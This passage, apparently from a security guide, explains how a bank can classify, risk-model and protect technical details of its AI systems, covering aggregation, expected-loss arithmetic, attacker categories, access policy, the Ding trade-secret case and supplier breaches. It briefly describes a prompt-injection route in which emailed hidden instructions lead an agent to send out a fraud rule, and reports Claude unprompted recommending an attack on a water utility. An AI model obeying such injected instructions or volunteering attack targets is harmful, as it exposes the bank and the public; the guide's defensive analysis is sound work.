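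The bank moved the twelve signs into a separate program that reads the conversation and alerts staff, because marking the whole prompt Restricted would not have changed what the assistant reveals. The list of signs now has its own entry, classified as Confidential, and the rest of the prompt can stay Internal. Splitting an entry like this often settles a disagreement about its level, though here the bank also had to change the system.

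### When harmless details add up

Details that are harmless separately can be sensitive together, which security specialists call aggregation. Suppose an outsider thinks the bank's assistant could use any of 8 language models, 5 filters and 4 document search tools, which makes 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 combinations. Learning only the model leaves 20 combinations, learning only the filter leaves 32, and learning only the search tool leaves 40. Someone who learns all three has one combination left, and can rent the same products and practise on a fairly close copy of the assistant without the bank noticing.

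Knowing some details can also help an attacker discover more. In its outline, NIST quotes its own earlier guidance on attacks that extract data from models: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract".

The bank can check the combinations of details that are shared together in a document, a talk or a package of files for a supplier. It can't check every possible combination, because its eleven details alone make 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. Before sharing a combination, the owner asks the five questions about it as if it were a single detail. The combination gets at least the level of its most sensitive part, and sometimes a higher one. A slide that names the model, the filter and the search tool might be Confidential even though each name is Internal.

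A bill of materials with every field on NIST's list would put the architecture, hyperparameters, system prompts and test results in one file, often for customers to read. The bank could keep the full version and give customers a shorter one. The asset register also brings information together, showing where every sensitive detail is and who can open it, so it should be classified as at least Confidential, even if it omits the values of those details.

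An AI office assistant that searches all the bank's files makes aggregation much easier. An employee, or an intruder with the employee's password, once had to read hundreds of Internal documents to piece together how the fraud system worked. Now they may be able to get a summary in a minute. The bank should test this by asking the assistant, from an ordinary staff account, how the fraud model decides which payments to block. If the answer reveals too much, the problem is probably the access rights to the files rather than any one label.

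### When a detail ages

The bank should lower a detail's classification level when the reasons for it no longer apply. Otherwise the Restricted list will keep growing, and people will stop taking it seriously. The reasons usually lapse when a flaw is fixed, a model is replaced, or the bank or someone else publishes the detail. Some details lose their value gradually, and the bank can catch these by reviewing each detail on the date set in the register.

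The security test report, the simplest example, is Restricted because it describes a way to make the assistant reveal other customers' balances. Once the engineers have fixed the flaw and the testers have failed to get around the fix, the harm falls to 1 and the report becomes Confidential. It shouldn't drop straight to Internal, because it also shows how the testers found the flaw, and the same approach might reveal another one.

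Replacing a model doesn't always make its details harmless. If the bank retires version 5 of the fraud model but version 6 uses 120 of the same 140 features, the old feature list is still a good guide to the new system and should stay Restricted. The owner has to compare each retired detail with whatever replaced it. Old information may mislead an attacker, as it did with the retrained deepfake detectors, but the bank shouldn't expect an ordinary update to have that effect.

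Deleting an old detail is often better than lowering its classification. ETSI requires organisations that retire a model or system to securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. The bank may have to keep some records to explain past decisions to a customer or regulator. It can move those to an archive that few people can open and delete the copies in notebooks and chat channels.

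### Common failures

Marking everything confidential is probably the most tempting mistake, because nobody gets into trouble for choosing a level that is too high. But if every document has the same label, staff can't use the label to see which ones need care. If they have to ignore it to do routine work, they will also ignore it when a document does need protection. The bank can count the entries at each level and ask owners to justify the high ones in a sentence. "Technical information" isn't a sufficient justification, because it doesn't answer the classification questions.

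Some organisations list only the model's weights, which are easy to list because they are a few large files that everyone knows are valuable. ETSI may unintentionally encourage this, because its provision on confidential assets names only training data and model weights, though its inventory rule is much broader. Such a register would be empty for the bank's assistant, because the weights belong to the supplier. A quick check is whether each system has at least one entry each for its settings, defences and test results.

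Labels also get lost when people copy information. Someone who pastes a paragraph from a report into a chat message leaves behind the label at the top of the report, and a screenshot or an exported spreadsheet may have no label. The label can be lost faster if an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a Restricted report and pastes the summary into an email.

It helps to put the label where people are likely to copy it, such as the first line of a configuration file or the name of a spreadsheet column. If software can read the labels, a mail system can block outgoing Restricted attachments. Some office software can give a new document the highest label of the files it came from, and the bank should check whether its AI assistant does this too. ISMS.online warns that staff won't follow labels that are hard to recognise and manage, so the bank would do better to label its Confidential and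 Restricted details properly and leave the Internal ones unlabelled.

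## Estimating the risk and what protection is worth

The bank can see from its register which details are sensitive, but to decide how much to spend on protecting them, it has to compare the cost of protection with the losses that protection would prevent.

### Technical details in the risk standards

ISO/IEC 27005 (current edition October 2022) gives guidance on the risk management that ISO/IEC 27001 requires. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and compares the results with its criteria for accepting risk. If a risk is too high, the organisation can stop the activity that causes it, make the harm less likely or less serious, share the cost (through insurance, for example), or knowingly accept it.

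Technical details are hard to fit into this process because a leak usually does no direct harm. A leak of the bank's review rule causes losses only later, if a fraudster uses the rule to keep payments below a score of 600 so that no investigator looks at the account. ISO calls such a chain of events, from the initial cause to the unwanted consequence, a risk scenario. The bank should include the leak in its analysis of payment fraud, as something that makes fraud more likely to succeed. Also listing it as a separate risk with its own losses would count the same money twice.

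The 2022 edition contrasts two approaches to finding risks. In the asset-based approach, the bank starts from an entry in its register and asks what an attacker could do with it. In the event-based approach, the bank starts from a fraud it fears and works back to what the fraudster would need to know. This second approach is a useful check on the register because it may reveal a detail that nobody listed.

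OWASP points out that ISO/IEC 27005 doesn't mention threats specific to AI. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 27090:2026, published in October 2026, covers those threats, and OWASP's AI Exchange contributed much of its content. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard includes at least a dozen threats, such as evasion, data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on the consequences, detection and mitigation of each. An annex maps the attacks to assets and to stages in an AI system's life.

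For each of these threats, the bank can check which entries in its register would make the attack easier. The feature list, for example, would help with evasion, and the list of the assistant's tools with prompt injection. The bank will also have to add some scenarios of its own because, according to ISO27001security, the standard largely disregards accidents and insiders. An employee who leaves with a copy of the investigators' manual is a more obvious threat to the review rule than anyone who attacks the model.

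### A formula for the expected loss

The expected loss is the average yearly loss that the bank would see over many years if conditions stayed the same:

L = N × D × (p0 + q × (p1 − p0))

- N is the number of attacks a year.
- D is the average loss from a successful attack.
- p0 is the success rate of attackers who don't know the detail.
- p1 is the success rate of attackers who do.
- q is the chance that an attacker has the detail.

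The part in brackets is the average success rate. Every attacker has a success rate of at least p0, and knowledge adds p1 − p0 for a share q of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic form to estimate the harm that criminals could do with AI, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success.

Suppose the bank faces 40 organised fraud attempts a year and loses 50,000 euros to each one that works. Fraudsters succeed 10% of the time without the review rule and 25% of the time with it, and there is a 30% chance that they have it. The expected loss is

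40 × 50,000 × (0.10 + 0.30 × 0.15) = 290,000 euros.

The bank could remove the rule from the investigators' manual, delete stray copies and let fewer people open the configuration file. If these measures cut q to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 230,000 euros. That would save 60,000 euros a year, so the measures would be worth taking if they cost 40,000 euros a year.

That conclusion depends heavily on the gain from knowledge. The saving is N × D × the reduction in q × the gain, which here is 400,000 euros times the gain. At a gain of 10 percentage points, the bank saves 40,000 euros and breaks even. At 5 points, it would spend 40,000 euros to save 20,000.

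A sturdier fraud model might be a better purchase than secrecy. If it held both informed and uninformed attackers to a 5% success rate, the expected loss would be 100,000 euros. The bank could pay up to 170,000 euros a year for such a model and do no worse than with secrecy, which costs it 270,000 in losses and protection together. Secrecy would then add nothing, because attackers would gain nothing from knowing the rule. Few real improvements would remove that gain completely, but even if informed attackers still succeeded 8% of the time, hiding the rule would save only 12,000 euros.

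It also helps to split an attack into steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. If a fraudster takes over a customer's account half the time and then gets money past the bank's checks 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 10%. Knowing the review rule might raise the chance at the second step to 50%, and the overall rate to 25%. Even if the leaked detail let the fraudster pass the checks every time, the overall rate would be only 50% unless accounts also became easier to take over. The bank could therefore reduce the value of a leaked rule by making customers' logins more secure.

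### Measuring the gain with paired tests

The bank can estimate N and D from its fraud records, but those records won't show which fraudsters knew the rule. Published experiments are little help either, since they mostly concern image classifiers. The bank can measure the gain itself by running the same test with two teams and giving the rule to only one of them.

Both teams attack a copy of the payment system that contains invented customers. They get the same tools and the same time, and the bank assigns people to teams at random so that the most skilled attackers don't all end up on one team. The bank also decides beforehand what counts as a success, such as the money leaving the account and no investigator opening a case within a day.

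Suppose each team makes 100 independent attempts, and the uninformed team succeeds 10 times and the informed team 25 times. The measured gain is 15 points, but luck affects both results. The usual approximation for a 95% interval puts the margin of error at

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 points either way. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, which makes the protection worth between 20,000 and 100,000 euros a year. As it costs 40,000, the test doesn't settle the matter.

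The best estimate still favours buying the protection, and a bank that had to decide immediately should probably buy it. If the bank can wait, it could run a bigger test or look for cheaper protection. At the same success rates, the test would need about 430 attempts per team to raise the bottom of the interval above 10 points. If deleting stray copies and tightening access to one file would reduce q by the same amount for less than 20,000 euros, the bank could go ahead without a more precise estimate of the gain.

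The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is hard to arrange. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models try to trigger 18 known flaws in the Firefox browser, 50 times each. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered seven of them on all 50 tries. Repeating an attack on one of those seven would give almost no information about the other eleven.

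The same thing could happen in the bank's test. If each team had only 20 ideas and tried each one five times, with the same result every time, the interval would run from roughly −8 to 38 points. The bank should therefore count different frauds rather than repetitions. It could also have both teams attempt the same 100 frauds and compare the results one by one. At best, every fraud that worked for the uninformed team would also work for the informed one, and the interval would narrow to about 8 to 22 points, which would still leave the decision open.

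AI agents make bigger tests affordable. The bank can start each attempt with a fresh copy of an agent, with or without the rule in its instructions, whereas a person who has read the rule can't forget it. But copies of one agent tend to try the same approaches, and the rule may help an agent more or less than it would help a human fraudster.

Where a test isn't practical, the bank can ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes setting a baseline, collecting each expert's estimate with a range around it, and having a computer draw values from those ranges many times to see how much the result varies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried the method with nine security experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than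 about the chances of success, so the bank's own records of N and D may be more useful than an outside opinion. Murray and colleagues also tried AI-simulated experts, who gave probabilities close to the human ones but quantities up to 70% lower.

### Who the attackers are

Using one value of q for every attacker ignores large differences between them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories and gives the budget for a single operation in each.

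| Category | People and time | Budget | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
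| OC4 | A hundred specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders are in OC3 because they take about as much effort to defend against as a criminal group. An insider has far less money and expertise than such a group, but already has access.

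RAND updated this work in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same five definitions to know-how, meaning the techniques that make AI systems better. The report lists 44 ways to obtain these techniques, six of which are specific to know-how. Its panel of 20 experts considered several of the 44 feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake.

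These are expert judgements, not measurements, and a competitor would want such know-how more than a fraudster would. But the bank's review rule is just as easy to leak, because someone can say "They check anything between 600 and 850" in a few seconds of casual conversation.

The bank can use the categories to divide its 40 attacks. Suppose 30 come from amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) and cost 10,000 euros each when they succeed, while the other 10 come from organised groups (OC3) and cost 170,000 each. The average loss is still 50,000. Reducing q from 30% to zero for only the amateurs and lone professionals would save 13,500 euros a year. Reducing it from 30% to 10% for only the organised groups would save 51,000. A cheap access control that keeps out casual snoopers may be worth having, but the bank should spend most of its protection budget on preventing leaks to organised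 criminals, who can bribe an investigator.

RAND also warns that its feasibility scores apply to a single operation, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is higher. If each of 40 groups had a 1% chance of getting the rule, the chance that at least one got it would be about 33%. q would stay near 1% if that group kept the rule to itself, but could approach 33% if it posted the rule on a forum before the others attacked.

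### What cheaper AI attacks change

AI makes it easier to find technical details and recognise which ones matter. According to ASIS's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*, attackers use AI to speed up reconnaissance. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who used Claude for reconnaissance in Mexico in early 2026. Without being asked, Claude identified a water utility's control interface and recommended attacking it. The attack failed, and ThreatDown sells security products, but the case shows how an attacker can benefit from a detail without knowing enough to look for it.

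Details can also leak through the AI tools that staff use. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Microsoft found a malicious browser extension that collected conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and affected almost 10,000 organisations. Malware that spread in August 2025 ran the AI coding tools it found on infected machines to search for passwords and keys, and leaked about 20,000 files from 225 victims. Both attacks raise q for anything engineers type into a chatbot or keep on a laptop.

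AI can also raise p0, because an attacker who can find new flaws needs inside information less. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has found an AI framework that exploits known flaws without human input.

The best evidence that AI could raise p1 comes from Xiao and colleagues' work on software patches. A patch fixes a flaw but also shows attackers where it was. Given patches for 21 flaws in Windows, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An OC2 attacker could afford five. Analysts at the security company Mandiant found in 2020 that most such flaws took a month or more to exploit, whereas Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour. However, an exploit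 is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues also didn't run the same test without the patches, so the result doesn't show how much the patches helped.

Keeping such models away from criminals gives only temporary protection. Help Net Security reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards, are about seven months behind closed ones at carrying out complex attacks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) adds that some open models already find flaws about as well as Mythos.

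The bank's decision depends on which of these effects is largest. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Loss without protection | Loss with protection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €290,000 | €230,000 | €60,000 |
| Attacks double to 80 a year | €580,000 | €460,000 | €120,000 |
| Details get out more easily: q is 60% without protection and 50% with it | €380,000 | €350,000 | €30,000 |
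| Uninformed attackers improve: p0 rises to 20% | €430,000 | €410,000 | €20,000 |
| Informed attackers improve: p1 rises to 40% | €380,000 | €260,000 | €120,000 |

Every change increases the bank's losses, but secrecy becomes more valuable in only two of the four cases. Murray and colleagues also found mixed results when they modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the total risk in seven, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the nine. Their estimates reflect the AI of October 2025, which is now out of date, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

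Most of the 2026 evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software. It supports a rise in q and p0 fairly well, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI widens or narrows the gap between informed and uninformed attackers on a system like the bank's. The sturdier model seems the safer purchase because its benefit doesn't depend on that gap, although better attackers could raise its 5% too.

ISO recommends reviewing individual scenarios on a short cycle and the wider context on a longer one, or after major changes. The bank could apply this by repeating the paired test whenever it changes the fraud model or a much stronger AI model becomes available, and by reconsidering once a year who its attackers are.

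### What the formula leaves out

An average of past losses can miss rare, very large ones. Suppose 99% of successful frauds cost the bank 20,000 euros and the other 1% cost 3.02 million. The average is still 50,000. At about six successes a year, the bank would have a better than even chance of going ten years without a large loss. If it did, it would put D at 20,000, conclude that hiding the rule saves only 24,000 euros a year, and refuse to pay 40,000 for it.

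Murray and colleagues found the same problem in the experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. A few extreme outcomes pulled the average above the range that contained the middle half of the results. The bank should therefore describe its worst plausible fraud separately and ask whether it could survive that loss, regardless of the average.

The formula also doesn't account for attacks succeeding together. If the review rule reaches all the fraudsters at once or none of them, the bank loses about 500,000 euros in three years out of ten and about 200,000 in the other seven. The average is still 290,000 euros, but the bank may never see a year with that loss, and it needs bigger reserves to cover the bad years. Protection that reduces q to 10% cuts the chance of a bad year to one in ten, which may be worth more to a cautious bank than the average saving of 60,000 euros.

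N is not independent of q either. Criminals prefer targets where they expect to succeed, so a leaked rule could attract fraudsters who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If a leak doubled the number of attacks from 40 to 80, the bad year would cost a million euros. The expected loss would then be 440,000 euros without protection and 280,000 with it, so protection would save 160,000 instead of 60,000.

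So far, D has included only the bank's own losses. It leaves out the losses of customers who won't get their money back, and those of other banks that may face the same criminals once they have more money and experience. ISO/IEC 27090 doesn't fill this gap because, as ISO27001security explains, it concentrates on threats that concern the system's owner. RAND argues that leaving such decisions to one security team is a problem when the organisation's responsibilities go beyond its own finances.

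If each successful fraud cost other people another 50,000 euros, hiding the rule would prevent 120,000 euros of harm to them a year, and a gain of only 5 points would justify its cost. The bank should consider this harm alongside its own losses when it sets the budget, because it won't appear in the bank's accounts.

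## Writing the policy, training staff and auditing

The bank expects to save about 60,000 euros a year by protecting its review rule, but it will save nothing until 60 investigators and 8 engineers change how they handle it. They need a policy with handling instructions for each classification level, because a label alone doesn't include any. The bank also needs a way to check whether they follow the policy.

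### A one-page policy

OWASP counts ISO/IEC 27002 controls 5.1, on policies, and 5.10, on the acceptable use of information, among the most relevant to AI security. The bank probably already has general policies on both, so one extra page on technical details, such as the one below, should be enough.

| | Public | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | Anyone | All staff | Teams that work with it | People or job roles that the owner has named |
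| Where to store it | Anywhere | Any of the bank's systems | Folders and repositories that only those teams can open | One approved place for each detail, with no copies on laptops |
| Who approves access | Nobody | Nobody, for staff | The team's manager | The owner, for six months at a time |
| What the system logs | Changes | Changes | Changes and downloads | Every view, search, copy and download |
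| When access ends | Never | On the last working day | On leaving the team | On leaving the team, on resigning, or when the approval runs out |
| Outside tools, such as chatbots and translators | Any | Any tool that the bank has a contract for | Only tools whose supplier may not keep the text or train on it | None |
| AI agents | Any | Any agent that the bank has approved | Approved agents with no more access than the person using them | Only agents that the owner has named, and that cannot send anything outside the bank |
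| Suppliers | Any | Under an ordinary contract | Under a contract that covers copies and deletion | Named people, working on the bank's own systems |

The page should also name someone who answers questions within a working day. On the same page, the bank should ask staff to report their own mistakes at once and should promise not to punish honest ones.

Approvals for Restricted details expire because people rarely ask for their access to be removed. Without an expiry date, an engineer who helped with one incident could keep reading the review rule for years. Approving 60 investigators one by one would be pointless, so the owner approves their job role, and the personnel system adds and removes people as they change jobs. Closing someone's account often doesn't end their access, because shared links, logins to suppliers' websites and access keys they created for scripts may keep working.

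A ban on outside tools will fail if staff have nothing to use instead, because some engineers will photograph the screen and ask a chatbot on their own phone. The bank does better to pay for one approved assistant and control which browser extensions people can install. The malicious extension that Microsoft found in 2025 collected conversations regardless of what contract the employer had signed.

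An office assistant should open only the files that its user can open. If an administrator built the assistant's search index from an account that could read everything, its answers may include text from files the user has no right to see, and this can happen without anyone noticing. An agent is most dangerous when it can read the review rule, read emails from strangers and send messages. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to find the rule and send it out, and the rule would leak without any employee doing anything wrong. Removing any one of those abilities prevents this. For Restricted details, the bank removes the ability to send anything outside.

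### Need to know and its cost

At the top two levels, people get access only to the information their work requires, a rule called need to know. Suppose each person who can open a document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, with 200 readers, and about 1% with 10. This calculation probably overstates the rule's benefit, because the 10 people who keep access know the subject best and are the ones a rival would most want to recruit.

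The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided some of its work into compartments, a practice known as "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff in shared offices could discuss it only with colleagues on the project. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection.

A Reuters investigation of November 2026, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, describes OpenAI as much more open in other places. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that most of its code was in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and the chat service Slack. Some employees had warned management and the board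 about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or critical details of the models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources confirmed the restrictions. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a company can guard its most valuable files well and still leave many useful details where every engineer can read them.

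Two break-ins suggest that this matters. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means that those channels contained details about GPT-4. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The firm said they reached the shared repository through those accounts.

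The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but intruders and insiders can now use AI agents to search that much material. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, Alfozan had found internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia by using an AI tool meant for employees. The same kind of search would also find technical details. The bank should therefore log the questions staff ask its assistant as well as the files they open.

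Applying need to know also has a cost that is easy to leave out of the budget, because it comes out of other people's working time. If the bank moves the review rule from the investigators' manual to a separate system, each investigator might lose 10 minutes a week logging in. Over 46 working weeks, 60 investigators would lose 460 hours, which at 50 euros an hour is 23,000 euros. That is more than half of the 40,000 euros the bank expected to pay for protection in total.

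Restricting access to information harms research more than routine work because nobody can predict what information a researcher will need. Someone who can't read about a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

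Compartments can also keep out people who would notice that something is unsafe. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The company said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this, saying that they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled and that they had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control.

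Outsiders can't judge who is right. But a company that can point to a register entry and a written rule is in a better position than one that can only say a detail was obviously sensitive. The register and the rule also help staff, who can check them before they speak.

Anthropic has tried a compromise with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but told its employees not to share some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. With an exception like this, both sides know what can be shared, but it also prevents METR from examining the kind of design that worried the three researchers at OpenAI.

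The bank can often restrict sensitive details without keeping its own data scientists from related work. Everyone on the team could read that version 5 of the fraud model misses some frauds involving new payees, and colleagues would know whom to ask about it, but only the people fixing the problem could open the examples.

### A thief with permission: the Ding case

Limiting access to staff who need it does little to prevent misuse by those staff. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Google restricted this technology to staff whose duties required access, logged transfers to file-sharing services, monitored some transfers for possible leaks, and trained every employee to protect its intellectual property. Ding was authorised to see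 confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them as part of his job.

In May 2022, Ding began copying text from Google's documents into the Notes application on a company laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The uploads continued for almost a year.

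Google noticed a different upload by Ding in December 2023. He told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at a conference in Beijing. According to the indictment, Google searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first. Security cameras also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

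Google already had the records but apparently had no reason to check them until the December upload, which should have been enough. A sensible rule for the bank is to respond to a single suspicious transfer by searching everything that person has moved in the past two years before accepting a signed explanation.

The first indictment accused Ding of taking more than 500 files. According to Courthouse News, the government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, but the trial concerned only 105 of the documents.

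US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of those 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the content was already in published patents. Ding's lawyer said of the documents' ratings, "No one seemed to know what the system was." The claim of wide access is hard to reconcile with the indictment's account of access limited by job duties, although both could be true of different documents.

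The jury was not persuaded and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An organisation can therefore win such a case with untidy labels, but it has to spend part of the trial defending them.

In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven convictions for trade secret theft stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The standard range was zero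 to six months, which the judge thought too low. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US has also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding wanted to copy Google's technology rather than attack it, and the defence said that he never used the documents. A fraudster's accomplice in the bank would need far fewer than 14,000 pages. The accomplice could simply memorise the review rule, which monitoring file transfers would not catch, so the bank has to rely on being able to change the rule within a week.

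### Suppliers and contractors

The company that maintains the investigators' case software holds a copy of the review rule, and the first question is whether it needs one. Its engineers have to know that the software compares a score with two limits, but they could do nearly all their work with invented limits of 300 and 500.

Contractors who prepare training data can learn more about a model than their customers may realise. If the bank tells a contractor who is labelling old payments as honest or fraudulent to "look at how recently the customer added the payee", it reveals one of the model's input features. A company that orders a thousand difficult questions on contract law has probably told the contractor where its model is weak. The bank could split the work between two contractors or mix in questions it doesn't need, though both cost money.

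For whatever it does have to share, the bank should put these points in the contract:

- which details the supplier receives, and which of its staff may open them;
- where it stores them, and how it protects that storage;
- whether it may use subcontractors, or put the material into AI tools;
- how soon it must report a break-in, for example within 24 hours;
- what it must return or delete when the work ends, including backups;
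- the bank's right to inspect all this.

Deletion is the hardest of these to check. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything while more than 500 confidential files were still in his account. A supplier's certificate is not much stronger as proof, because even an honest supplier may not know about every copy. Letting the supplier's staff work on the bank's own systems is safer, because the bank can then close their accounts itself. If the material has to leave those systems, the bank can encrypt it and keep control of the key. Destroying the key then makes the stored copies unreadable, except any that somebody saved in decrypted form.

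A break-in at Mercor shows how little a customer can do once the material has been stolen. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. These versions stole login details from any system that installed them. Mercor (2026) confirmed that the attack had affected it and said in June that its investigation was complete. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor said in its notice that the incident compromised sensitive personal data.

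Much less is known about what happened to its customers' technical details. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, said reports that the attackers had obtained customers' datasets and information about secret AI projects were unconfirmed. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code, and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages. A Meta spokesman confirmed, in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

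Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies affected. A contract clause would not have kept the altered tool off Mercor's computers. Prompt notice and a list of what Mercor held would have helped its customers afterwards, but the attackers would have had less to find only if customers had sent Mercor less.

### Training people to recognise a sensitive detail

Most people who give away technical details are trying to be helpful. They answer a question, or make a job sound interesting. General advice to "protect confidential information" doesn't help them, because they don't think of what they are saying as confidential. Examples from their own work do. The bank could use these:

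| Who | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | "We score payments with decision trees." | A chart of the kinds of fraud that the current model misses |
| Recruiters | "You need experience in fraud detection." | "You'll replace our current filter, which has trouble with voice scams." |
| Sales staff | "Our investigators look at unusual payments." | "Nobody looks at anything that scores under 600." |
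| Speakers | Why fraudsters keep changing their methods | A screenshot of the live settings page |
| Customer support | "We stopped this payment for security reasons." | "It would have gone through if you had added the payee a month ago." |

Examples of harmless disclosures are as important as examples of harmful ones, because staff who don't know what they may say will either ignore the rules or say nothing. Recruiters, for example, need to be able to describe a job in order to fill it.

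Each group is also prone to disclosing details in different situations. Speakers usually prepare their slides with care and then give away a number when answering a question, so they should practise declining with a reply such as "I can't go into the settings, but I can tell you how we test them." Talks and articles also need a separate review before release. Recruiters and hiring managers should expect that some candidates work for a competitor or a criminal group, and save detailed questions about defences until the person has joined. Researchers get invitations to paid telephone interviews about their industry, in which a stranger may ask much more specific questions than the invitation suggested.

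Staff will probably learn more from twenty minutes with their own team's documents than from an hour of general slides. The trainer can hand out an old job advert or conference talk and ask which details would help an attacker.

Nobody seems to have measured whether training of this kind reduces leaks. The nearest good evidence concerns phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or enter a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital group. Over eight months, more than 19,500 employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns. Some of those who fell for a message got training on the spot and others got none. On average, the trained groups failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Having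 recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference, and most people spent very little time on the training material.

The result doesn't carry over directly. Phishing messages are designed to deceive busy people, most of whom already know that phishing exists. A recruiter may not know that a supplier's weakness is sensitive, and telling someone a fact is easier than changing a reflex. Speakers also have weeks to review their slides, whereas people decide about an email in seconds. But people can disclose details in conversation as quickly as they click a link, and for those disclosures the hospital's experience is discouraging.

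The experiment does give a reason not to treat a completed course as evidence that people behave differently. The bank could run its own small test by training a random half of the 40 people due to give talks this year. A reviewer who doesn't know who was trained would count the sensitive details in everyone's draft slides, and the bank would then train the other half.

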